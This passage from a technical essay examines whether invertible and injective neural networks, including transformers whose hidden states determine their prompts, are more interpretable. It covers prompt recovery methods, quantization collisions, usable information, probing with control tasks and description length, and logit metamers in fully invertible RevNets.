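A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which takes up no volume in the space of parameters. To rule out the first possibility, the proof needs only one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, this setting effectively switches off everything except that token's own vector and position. If they differ earlier, it makes an attention head, which moves information between positions, copy the first differing token to the end. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the parameter settings that fail to separate at least one pair still take up no volume in total.

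The remaining step is to show that training cannot cause a collision, where two prompts get the same code. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of parameters, but except on a set of measure zero, it cannot flatten a region with volume into one without. The parameters therefore keep a continuous distribution after any finite number of steps, and the probability that they land exactly on a collision remains zero.

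A transformer's layers can still map different vectors to the same output, but they almost surely don't do this to the vectors that actual prompts produce. Despite the paper's title, such a model is injective rather than invertible, because most vectors of the right length do not encode any prompt.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the same argument from the hidden layers to the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, which implies that two different prompts almost surely produce different probabilities too.

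Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code in six language models, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two codes was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. The threshold for a collision was 0.000001. The closest pairs they inspected were snippets of computer code that differed only in blank lines at the end. They also took the ten prompts with the closest codes, added every possible next token to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

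Prompts had different codes even when they called for the same answer. In one test, 10,000 prompts each began with a different passage and ended with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token was "dog" each time, but no two prompts had the same code.

However, the theorem guarantees distinct codes only for an idealized model that computes with exact real numbers. A single real number could store a prompt of any length because it has infinitely many digits, but a computer stores each number in finitely many bits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last code consists of 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits in a 16-bit format. Identifying one of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than codes, and some prompts must share a code. The model accepts much longer prompts. Almost all possible prompts of that length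 are gibberish, so nobody is likely to come across a collision by chance.

### Recovering a prompt from its codes

Nikolaou and colleagues also developed a procedure called SIPIT to recover a prompt from its hidden codes, since distinct codes alone do not provide a way to do this. It requires the model's weights and the codes at every position in one layer. It starts with the first position, where the code depends only on the first token, and tries tokens from the vocabulary until one reproduces the code. It then keeps that token fixed and repeats the search for the second position, and so on. It uses gradients to try likely tokens first, and a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V takes at most T × V trials.

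SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, an older language model. It took 28 seconds on average, while trying tokens in random order took over an hour. It also recovered all the prompts from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a variant that optimizes a continuous vector at each position and chooses a token only at the end. It exactly recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts in GPT-2 with 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5% with 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimization steps. SIPIT recovered all the prompts in their comparison and was at least 27 times faster. Most of the variant's failures involved common function words, whose vectors lie close to those of many other tokens. A wider search usually found the right token, so the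 errors came from the search rather than from missing information.

These methods have a much easier task than the theorem might suggest, because they identify one token at a time, with all the earlier tokens already known. The theorem implies that the last code alone determines the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues offer no efficient way to recover the prompt from it and leave that problem to future work. *Rep2Text* (2025) makes the same distinction and examines how much of the input a single last-token code retains.

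In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) could recover very little of a text from a model's last code. He calls a model invertible only if its inverse can be found with a feasible amount of computation, which he set at about 96 hours on an older graphics processor. Within that budget, he trained decoders to reconstruct texts of 512 tokens. They got 5.0% of the tokens right for a small transformer trained to predict the next token, and 5.3% for a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The Llama figure rose to 34.8% for texts of only 16 tokens.

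These are lower bounds, since a better decoder might recover more. But a new decoder trained in the same way recovered 33.5% from a small transformer that had learned to reproduce its input, so the method can extract a good deal more when the code stores the text in an accessible form.

The last code retains enough signal to recognize its prompt in a list, which is easier than reconstructing the prompt from nothing. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 ways of adding random noise to such codes. The noise was meant to stop an attacker who knows its distribution from picking out the right prompt among 50,000 alternatives. None of the methods gave even moderate privacy while leaving the code moderately useful for predicting the next token. So the codes differ in more than distant decimal places, at least for the 32- and 64-token prompts tested.

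### Rounding the weights and rounding the codes

Companies often round a language model's weights to save memory, which is called quantization. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits and found no collisions. With 4-bit weights, the smallest distance between final codes in Llama-3.1-8B increased from 1.27 to 2.28. But von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits in the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

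The experiments differ in what they round. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network, which still computes its codes with high precision. The theorem does not cover this network, because its parameters no longer come from a continuous distribution, but nothing forces its codes to be identical. In the other experiment, von Strauss ran the network as usual and then rounded the codes. With 4 bits, each coordinate can take only about 16 values, so two slightly different codes can easily become identical.

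A simple condition determines when rounding the codes is safe. Suppose a code has d coordinates and the allowed values are δ apart. Rounding moves each coordinate by at most δ/2, and so moves the whole code by at most √d × δ/2. Two codes at a distance m can meet only if their combined movement is at least m. There can be no collision if

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt d},$$

where m is the smallest distance between any two codes. For Llama-3.1-8B, √d is 64. Rounding to 8 bits is then safe if the largest coordinate in the layer is less than about twice m, while 4 bits requires it to be less than about an eighth of m. Von Strauss reports that the 8-bit condition fits the absence of collisions at that precision, and that the 4-bit condition fails in the deeper layers, where most of the collisions occurred. Failing it does not make a collision certain, since the condition assumes the worst case.

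The count of 1,713 also depends on a crude rounding method. It used one scale for each layer, set by the layer's largest value, so a few extreme coordinates could leave most of the others with very few levels. Adapting the scale to each coordinate would probably cause fewer collisions. Longer prompts, however, leave less room for rounding, because the codes in the most compressed pairs moved less for each differing token as prompts grew.

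### Whether injectivity gives interpretability a foundation

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude from their theorem that last-token codes faithfully encode the full input, "giving a sound foundation for causal and probing analyses". If they are right, the hope that lossless networks are easier to explain would apply to language models that people already use.

But the proof first establishes injectivity for random parameters, before any training. A newly initialized language model produces gibberish and has learned nothing to explain, yet it gives every prompt a different code, just as it does after training. Losslessness therefore cannot be what makes a trained model understandable.

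Measurements before and after training are consistent with this. When von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch, the separation between its closest codes, relative to their average length, stayed around 0.2 throughout. Badger's decoders recovered 4.7% of the tokens from an untrained transformer and 5.0% from the trained one. Training made these models useful but had little effect on either measure of how well they preserve their input.

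The theorem also weakens the contrast between invertible and conventional networks on which the original hope rested. In the idealized sense, conventional language models preserve all the information in their input too, yet researchers still struggle to explain them. Even the next-token probabilities identify the prompt, but nobody can tell from these probabilities how the model produced them.

Losslessness might still be useful even if it isn't sufficient. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that if a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a hidden code, fails, "it is not because the information is missing". If a probe failed to find the subject of a sentence in the last code, a researcher without the theorem might conclude that the network had discarded the subject. The theorem shows that the code still determines the subject, at least when the code has enough precision, so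 the problem lies in the probe or in how the code holds the information.

The same guarantee also makes successful probes less informative. If the code determines the prompt, it determines every fact about the prompt, including whether its number of letters is prime. The code of any such model, trained or not, therefore contains the subject of the sentence, so finding it there is no evidence that the model has learned grammar. Learning about the model requires testing something more specific, such as how easily a probe can read the subject or whether the model uses it.

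Injectivity provides even less support for causal analyses, in which a researcher changes a code and observes the effect. Some proofs about alignment maps, which are invertible functions that re-express a code in terms of a proposed algorithm, do assume injectivity. But the injectivity theorem covers only codes that prompts produce, and an edited code usually isn't one of them. When it isn't, the theorem can't be used to predict how the model will behave.

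## Information that is present and information that can be read out

A lossless code determines every fact about its input, but some of those facts are easy to extract and others are impractical to extract. Someone who wants to understand a network needs to know which are which, and they can't learn this from the fact that the code is lossless, because a code stays lossless however thoroughly an invertible function scrambles it.

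### Why mutual information cannot measure readability

Let Z be a hidden code, Y some fact about the input and f any invertible function. Computing f cannot add information about Y, and neither can undoing it, so

$$I(Z;Y) \;\ge\; I(f(Z);Y) \;\ge\; I(f^{-1}(f(Z));Y) \;=\; I(Z;Y).$$

Neither an invertible map nor its inverse can increase a code's mutual information with a label, and applying both returns the original code, so the mutual information stays the same throughout. For example, one code might have a coordinate that is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and a second code might mix this coordinate invertibly with thousands of others. Anyone can read the animal from the first code, but perhaps nobody can read it from the second, even though both have the same mutual information with the animal.

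In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) used invertible networks to show that information can become easier to read out even when its amount stays the same. They cut images of handwritten digits in half and gave each half to its own Real NVP network with 30 coupling layers. They trained the networks to maximize an estimate of the mutual information between the two codes. The true mutual information was the same for every setting of the weights, so training could not increase it. Yet during training, a linear classifier became steadily better at identifying the digit from the code of the top half, and surpassed the 85% accuracy it achieved on the raw pixels. The researchers attribute the improvement to biases in the estimate.

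Tschannen and colleagues also trained the same architecture to make linear classification as hard as possible. A new classifier trained on the resulting code did worse than one trained on raw pixels. So the same lossless architecture can make the digit easier or harder to read, depending on its weights. They compare this to a PNG file, which preserves every pixel of an image, although a linear classifier would probably do worse on the file's compressed bits than on the pixels.

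Readability and a stable inverse can conflict. In another experiment, the researchers started a network that could be invertible, but did not have to be, close to the identity function, which is easy to invert. They added a little random noise to the images so that discarding anything would lose information. During training, linear classification improved while the network became harder to invert numerically, apparently because it was suppressing the noise.

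### A cipher with the structure of a reversible network

The Feistel cipher is the hardest case for anyone who expects reversible networks to be readable. It splits a message into two halves, L and R, and repeatedly applies the step

$$L' = R, \qquad R' = L \oplus F(R, k).$$

Here k is the secret key and ⊕ is XOR, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The recipient undoes the step by computing R = L′ and then L = R′ ⊕ F(L′, k). Apart from some reshuffling of positions, the i-RevNet block that Jacobsen and colleagues liken to it is

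$$x' = \tilde x, \qquad \tilde x' = x + F(\tilde x).$$

A reversible network adds real numbers where a Feistel cipher combines bits, and its function F depends on trained weights instead of a key. Both have an exact inverse for any choice of F. The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977, applies sixteen Feistel rounds, and its designers chose F so that the output would look random to anyone without the key. A structure that guarantees an exact inverse can therefore still produce a code that is meant to be unreadable.

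How random data looks depends on the observer's computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyses pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string of bits. Suppose a 256-bit seed produces a million bits of output. For an observer with unlimited computing power, the output contains at most 256 bits of uncertainty, since that observer could try every seed. For a realistic observer without the seed, it contains nearly a million. Finzi and colleagues mention JAX, a common numerical library that produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. The encryption loses none of the information in this orderly input.

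A researcher usually has the network's weights, and so in effect the key, but decoding with them only returns the input. Someone who decrypts an intercepted order learns what the order says, but not what the fortieth bit of the ciphertext stands for. That bit may not stand for anything, because it depends on the whole message in a complicated way. Likewise, the weights of an i-RevNet specify exactly how to compute each coordinate from the photograph, but a researcher could follow all the millions of multiplications involved without learning what the coordinate means.

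A cipher shows that an encoding can be reversible without being readable, since its output is unreadable without the key. But it is a poor model of trained networks, because nobody trains a classifier to scramble its input. Training makes the class easier to read out from deeper layers, in conventional networks as well as in the i-RevNet.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that does depend on how a code is arranged. They start by choosing a class of readers, 𝒱, such as all logistic regressions or all neural networks of a certain size. Each reader f takes a code z and gives a probability for every possible value of Y. It pays a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct value, which is 0 bits for complete confidence in the right answer, 1 bit for a probability of ½ and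 2 bits for ¼. The uncertainty that remains is the average penalty of the best reader in the class:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[z](y)\big].$$

Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that comes from seeing the code, where ∅ means that the reader sees nothing:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid Z).$$

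Every class must include readers that ignore the code, so usable information is never negative. The formula gives ordinary mutual information if the class contains every possible function, and the R² score multiplied by the variance of Y if the class contains only linear predictors with a fixed Gaussian error. Spiridonov and colleagues note that the recovery scores they measured in image networks are therefore close to usable information for a linear reader.

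Xu and colleagues use encryption as their main example. If someone with unlimited computation could convert an encrypted message into its plain text and back, the two versions have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic. But for a program that classifies ordinary text, the encrypted message has almost no usable information about the topic, and decrypting the message creates usable information.

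Their experiment with videos of moving digits is a less extreme example. When the digits moved deterministically, every pair of frames had the same mutual information, but a neural network of limited power could predict nearby frames more easily than distant ones. The researchers used these differences to recover the order of the frames, as long as the frames were fewer than nine steps apart. Similarly, all layers of a reversible network have the same mutual information with any given fact about the input, and some would be more informative than others only to a reader of limited power.

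The dependence on a reader also matters in practice. Some methods train a network to remove a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, from its codes so that a second network cannot predict it. Xu and colleagues tested such codes on three datasets and found that the type of network used in training usually could not predict the attribute, but other types still could. So even when usable information is zero for one class of readers, another class may be able to recover the attribute.

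### One coupling step that hides a bit

A small example shows how a lossless layer changes usable information. Let a and b be two independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let a coupling step add a to b modulo 2. This is the same as XOR, so the step turns (a, b) into (a, a ⊕ b):

| a | b | Code after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |

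The four inputs have four different codes, so the step is invertible and the code still has 1 bit of mutual information with b.

Now take logistic regression as the class of readers. It computes a score w₀ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ from the code (c₁, c₂), and a higher score means a higher predicted probability that b = 1. Before the step, c₂ equals b. A large weight on c₂ therefore lets the reader assign the correct value of b a probability arbitrarily close to 1, so it extracts 1 bit.

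After the step, b is 1 for the codes (0, 1) and (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the reader has to score the first pair high and the second pair low. But each pair's scores add up to 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂, so raising the total for one pair raises it equally for the other. Since a confident mistake adds more to the penalty than a confident right answer takes off, the reader does best by setting every weight to zero and always answering ½. Its average penalty is then 1 bit, the same as without the code, which means the usable information has fallen from 1 bit to 0.

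A reader that separates the codes with a straight line can still reach 75% accuracy by guessing b = 0 for (0, 0) and b = 1 for the other three. But its probabilities score no better than a coin flip, because the penalty for its one mistake is at least as large as the total gain from its three correct answers.

Applying the same step again gives (a, a ⊕ a ⊕ b), which is (a, b), and the usable information returns to 1 bit. A reversible layer can therefore raise usable information as well as lower it, whereas the data processing inequality rules out such an increase in mutual information. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead describes it as no violation, because the computation creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The second description seems clearer, since the inequality is a theorem about mutual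 information and remains true.

The result also depends on the reader. If logistic regression is given the product c₁c₂ as an extra input, it can compute b exactly, as c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂, and so recover the full bit. One more coin flip is enough to hide b from this reader too. If the code is (a₁, a₂, a₁ ⊕ a₂ ⊕ b), a reader limited to single coordinates and products of two coordinates extracts no information about b.

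Logistic regression is only a rough stand-in for a person. It can't read b from the scrambled code, but anyone who knows the rule can, because b is 1 whenever the two bits differ. A linear classifier on the i-RevNet's final code would have 150,528 weights for each class, and it might identify the class easily without any person being able to follow how.

### How powerful a probe should be

Researchers who study language models ran into this problem when they began using probes. A typical probe takes the code of a word and predicts its part of speech, such as noun or verb. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a successful probe shows that the network represents parts of speech or only that the probe has learned to recognize them. They pointed out that if the code is lossless, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn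 any task from it.

Their remedy was to give each probe a meaningless task as well. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A probe can only do this by memorizing the tag of each word. Selectivity is the accuracy on real parts of speech minus the accuracy on random tags. These are the 2019 results for the first layer of ELMo that takes context into account, where ELMo is a language model from 2018:

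| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large one can learn random labels almost as well. Hewitt and Liang also probed a version of ELMo whose context layers were untrained. The large probe reached 97.1% accuracy on this version and 97.0% on the second context layer of the trained model, so accuracy alone shows no benefit from training. Selectivity was 8.8 for the trained layer and 1.6 for the untrained one, which suggests that the probe of the untrained layer relied much more on recognizing individual words.

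*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues instead that researchers should always use the best probe they can train. It treats probing as an attempt to measure the mutual information between a code and a linguistic property. Every probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that finds the property in the code and one that learns the task.

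But the argument undermines the whole exercise, as they themselves show. They assume that BERT, a language model from 2018, never gives the same code to two words in different sentences or positions. This was a plausible assumption in 2020, and the injectivity theorem for decoder-only models has since established something very similar. It follows that the codes determine the sentence, and so, writing S for the sentence and T for the property,

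$$I(T;S) = I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)).$$

A perfect probe would therefore measure how much information a sentence carries about its own grammar. That amount is a property of the language, such as English or Turkish, so it would be the same for any other injective network, trained or untrained.

The experiments by Pimentel and colleagues suggest that real probes, even deliberately powerful ones, measure how easily a learner can extract a property rather than mutual information. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. BERT's codes identify the word, so they cannot contain less information about its part of speech than fastText's vectors do. Yet in six of eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was no higher. In Turkish, the best probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT's codes and 0.23 with fastText's vectors. Pimentel and colleagues attribute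 this to the difficulty of learning from limited data. They conclude that the field should find a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", and name the work of Xu and colleagues as a possible one. The two camps disagree about the best probe for measuring mutual information, but neither thinks mutual information is the most important thing to know about a network.

Pimentel and colleagues also criticize control tasks, arguing that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorizing words is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a further problem when testing a probe that adds a trained prompt to a language model. The probe scored 74% on random tags, which made it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from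 the probe alone. This criticism seems right for lossless codes in particular, because a code that identifies a word also determines the word's random tag, given the list of tags. A real property must therefore differ from a random one in how much a reader has to learn to extract it.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort in bits. In their setup, Alice has the codes and the correct tags, Bob has only the codes, and the measure is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover every tag. In one version, she first sends the tags for 0.1% of the data uncompressed. Both train the same probe on these tags, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch, since tags the probe gives high probability take very few bits. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If the property is easy to read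 out, the probe becomes accurate early and the total message is short. A second version also sends the probe's weights and includes them in the bit count, and it gave similar results.

This measure clearly distinguishes real tags from random ones. On ELMo's lowest layer, which ignores context, a large probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the message for the random tags was much longer (267 kilobits against 163). Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags with eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags with all ten. They also compared a trained ELMo with one that had random weights above the lowest layer. Accuracy on parts of speech differed by only about two points (97.8% against 95.7%), but the message was about 50% longer for the random network.

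Having the codes shortens the description of the tags, on average, by at most the mutual information between the two. A lossless network keeps this limit as high as the input allows. A reader can get closer to the limit when the rule for predicting tags from codes is simple and takes few examples to learn, but losslessness doesn't guarantee either.

None of these measures removes the need to choose a type of probe. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) proposed scoring the whole trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity instead of one point on it. Even then, fastText appeared to encode more than BERT on simple tasks such as part-of-speech labelling, so the paper recommended harder tasks such as parsing whole sentences.

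### Matching the reader to the network

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) try to justify the choice of reader by looking at the network itself. They argue for linear readers because important parts of a transformer are linear. For example, the last layer computes its scores with a linear map, and attention heads use linear maps to copy information from one position to another. Saurez and colleagues prove that if such a map can extract a feature, the relevant part of the code lies in the same directions in every context.

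To test the role of the last layer, researchers trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe of the same hidden codes reached about 20%. In some other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. So a linear probe can miss information that the network uses to produce its answer.

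This is good evidence that the right probe depends on what comes next in the network, but it is a weaker defence of linear probes in general. The theorem assumes that a linear map can extract the feature, and transformers also contain nonlinear layers, which could use features that no linear probe would find. The i-RevNet averages its final code, then applies a ReLU and a linear map, so a linear probe of the averaged code is a reasonable approximation to what the network does there. That justification doesn't apply at earlier layers, where the next step is always a coupling block with a nonlinear inner network.

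Another option is to report results for several decoders, since the choice of decoder matters less when a comparison holds across them. Spiridonov and colleagues repeated their comparison of trained and random layers with nonlinear decoders of three increasing sizes. In 18 of 20 cases, the difference had the same direction with the linear decoder as with the largest nonlinear decoder.

Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut that concerns them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden code from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Codes from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among codes from the same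 position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, so they detected something beyond position.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This wording is misleading for a lossless code, which also encodes the random tags. High selectivity is evidence that the real property is easier to extract than an arbitrary one.

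The same difficulty arises for alignment maps, because a powerful enough map can find almost any structure in a lossless code. Even a property that a linear probe can extract may play no part in the network's decision. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that process both images and text whether a picture contained a particular object. Linear probes could read the colours and materials of the other objects from the hidden codes almost perfectly, although these were irrelevant to the question.

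## Information the network keeps and information it uses

Fedzechkina and colleagues could read the colours of irrelevant objects from a model's hidden codes, but this does not show whether the colours affected the model's answers. The problem is greatest in a lossless network, because its code determines every fact about the input. A list of what the code contains therefore cannot show which facts the network used to make a particular decision.

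Researchers normally have to test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing that information inside the network and seeing whether the output changes. One kind of invertible classifier reduces the need for such experiments because its final code separates the numbers that determine the decision from the rest.

### The fully invertible RevNet

The i-RevNet computes its class scores by averaging and projecting its final code, so the same coordinates contribute both to what the decision uses and to what it discards. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, removed this last step. Their network, the fully invertible RevNet, outputs as many numbers as it takes in and treats some of them directly as the class scores, or logits, one for each class. The largest logit determines the answer. The other outputs are the nuisance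 variables, which the decision does not use:

$$F(x) = z = (z_s, z_n).$$

Here z_s stands for the logits and z_n for the nuisance variables. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 logits, which would leave 149,528 nuisance variables for a photograph of the i-RevNet's input size.

For ImageNet, the researchers first applied a cosine transform, which expresses each channel of the final code as a sum of coarse and fine patterns. They used the coarse patterns as logits. This resembles the averaging in an ordinary classifier, but it loses no information because the fine patterns remain among the nuisance variables.

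The network's top-1 error was 29.5%, close to that of two conventional networks, VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%), but about 3 percentage points higher than that of the bijective i-RevNet. So the design reduced accuracy somewhat, but the network was still accurate enough for its mistakes to be worth studying.

### Images with the same scores and different contents

With this division, anyone can combine the logits of one image with the nuisance variables of another and run the network backwards:

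$$x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}\big(z_s(A),\, z_n(B)\big).$$

The result is a logit metamer. It has the same class scores as image A, apart from rounding errors, because the network is invertible and the logits were left unchanged. The name comes from the study of perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli that a person can't tell apart.

Jacobsen and colleagues found that the metamers looked like image B. They could make a picture of one class produce the same 1,000 scores as a picture of another class, and they could do the same with the ten scores of a network trained on handwritten digits. They call such a picture an invariance-based adversarial example. A person sees a different object but the network's answer stays the same, whereas in the more familiar kind, a barely visible change alters the answer.

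An artificial task shows how a classifier can be perfectly accurate and still have this fault. The inputs are points in 100 dimensions that lie on a sphere of radius 1 or a sphere of radius 10, and the classifier has to identify which sphere each point is on. Suppose it computes the distance from the centre using only the first 99 coordinates. The missing coordinate usually contributes about 1% of the squared distance, so the classifier still gets essentially every ordinary point right. But changing only the last coordinate can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output. A fully invertible RevNet trained on this task reached 100% accuracy, and the researchers could again move points between the spheres without changing its predictions.

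Invertibility does not cause the fault, because ResNet-152, a conventional network with no inverse, has it too. The researchers adjusted an image's pixels over 3,000 steps until the network's 1,000 logits approximately matched those of a different image, yet the picture still showed its original content. The invertible network needs only a single backward pass to give an exact match.

### Why training leaves class information unused

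The nuisance variables contain a lot of information about the class. On handwritten digits, a separate classifier trained only on these variables had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% of the network's own logits. A probe could therefore recover the digit from variables that the network, by construction, does not use in its decision.

Jacobsen and colleagues explain this with the chain rule of mutual information. An invertible network preserves all the information about the label y, which they divide in two ways:

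$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s \mid z_n).$$

Here I(y; zₙ | zₛ) is what the nuisance variables add about the label for someone who already knows the logits.

A dataset might contain equal numbers of pictures of the digits 0 and 1, with a single bright pixel that also marks which digit is shown. The label then carries 1 bit. If the logits record the pixel and the nuisance variables record the shape, the logits contain the full bit and the shape adds 0 bits, so the first sum is 1 + 0. The shape alone also contains the full bit and the logits add 0 bits, so the second sum is 1 + 0 as well. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, rewards giving the correct label a high probability. The pixel is enough for this, so training can succeed without moving the shape into the logits. If the pixel is then removed, the logits lose their information about the digit, even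 though the nuisance variables still record the shape.

### Independence cross-entropy

The researchers' remedy was to train the network to keep class information out of the nuisance variables. If I(y; zₙ) is zero, the second sum implies that all the information about the label has to come from the logits. Their objective, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier q that tries to predict the label from the nuisance variables:

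$$\min_{F}\,\max_{q}\; \big[-\log p(y \mid z_s) + \log q(y \mid z_n)\big].$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. In the second, q learns to predict the label from the nuisance variables while the network learns to prevent this. In practice, the researchers also added the likelihood objective of a normalizing flow, which encourages the nuisance variables to be independent of the logits.

On handwritten digits, the new objective left the network's test error almost unchanged, at 0.38%, but greatly changed its metamers. After ordinary training, gradually replacing the nuisance variables while keeping the logits fixed could turn almost any digit into any other, whereas after training with the new objective, the same procedure changed only the handwriting style.

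To test whether this made the classifier more reliable, the researchers added shortcuts to the training images. In one version, the position of a single pixel gave away the digit. In the other, every digit had its own type of background texture. They then removed the pixel or shuffled the textures. All the networks had made almost no errors on images with the shortcut intact, but their errors without it were high:

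| Network and training objective | Error with the pixel removed | Error with textures shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Fully invertible RevNet, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Fully invertible RevNet, independence cross-entropy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper reports improvements of up to 38 percentage points, but that figure compares the new method with the ResNet, so it includes the effect of changing the architecture. Within the same architecture, the objective reduced the error by about 22 points in the first test and 14 in the second. Both gains are large, but the network still misclassifies 60% of digits when their backgrounds change, so it relies heavily on the backgrounds.

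The nuisance variables also kept more information about the label than the researchers suggest. A new classifier trained on these variables had an error of 27.7%, which the researchers took as a sign that most of that information was gone. But guessing among ten digits gives an error of about 90%. Fano's inequality limits how accurate any classifier can be with a given amount of information. An error of 27.7% therefore means that the nuisance variables still held at least 1.6 of the label's 3.3 bits. A stronger classifier might have found more, for the same reason that Xu and colleagues could recover attributes that other networks had supposedly removed.

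The theorem behind the method requires the nuisance variables to contain no information about the label, so it doesn't strictly apply to this network. It also guarantees only that the logits still contain information about the label after the shortcut disappears. Mutual information doesn't measure how easily the label can be read from the logits, so the largest logit could still belong to the wrong class.

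### What a metamer reveals about a decision

The ability to generate logit metamers directly makes the fully invertible RevNet more transparent than a conventional network. A conventional network also gives many different images the same logits, but a researcher has to search for them one at a time. In the RevNet, the researcher can keep the logits fixed, choose any values for the nuisance variables and run the inverse to produce another such image. Every image with those logits corresponds to some choice of nuisance variables, so the architecture specifies exactly which differences between images do not affect the logits, and the inverse shows those differences as pictures.

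A classifier can use a feature even when a metamer visibly changes that feature without changing the logit. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, a and b, and an invertible network computes the logit a + b and the nuisance variable a. Image A is (3, 5), so its logit is 8. Image B is (7, 4), so its nuisance variable is 7. The metamer with A's logit and B's nuisance variable is (7, 1). If people mostly notice a, the metamer looks like image B. But a still affects the logit, since raising a alone by 1 raises the logit by 1. The logit stayed at 8 because the inverse changed b to compensate.

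Similarly, a photograph of a different animal may have the same scores because a faint pattern elsewhere in the image offsets the effect of the animal. The metamer shows that the combined change does not affect the network's scores. To learn whether the animal itself matters, a researcher has to change it separately, as in the experiments with the pixel and the textures. Because the method keeps the logits fixed, it does not identify the features that produced them.

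Metamers also may not resemble anything the network would meet. Jacobsen and colleagues note that recombined codes follow the distribution of real data only if the logits and nuisance variables are independent. After ordinary training they are far from independent, because each predicts the digit almost perfectly, so on real images both nearly always indicate the same digit. Real images therefore almost never combine the logits of a 3 with the nuisance variables of a 7, even if a metamer that does so looks like an ordinary 7. On ImageNet the metamers looked close to natural photographs, with occasional coloured artifacts. Metamers show how the classifier would behave on such images, which matters if someone might construct them, but they are weaker evidence about why it classified an ordinary photograph as it did.

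### Metamers of networks without an inverse

Researchers have since studied metamers in many conventional networks. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjusted random noise over 24,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen layer, and therefore at every later layer. They used 400 photographs and asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories.

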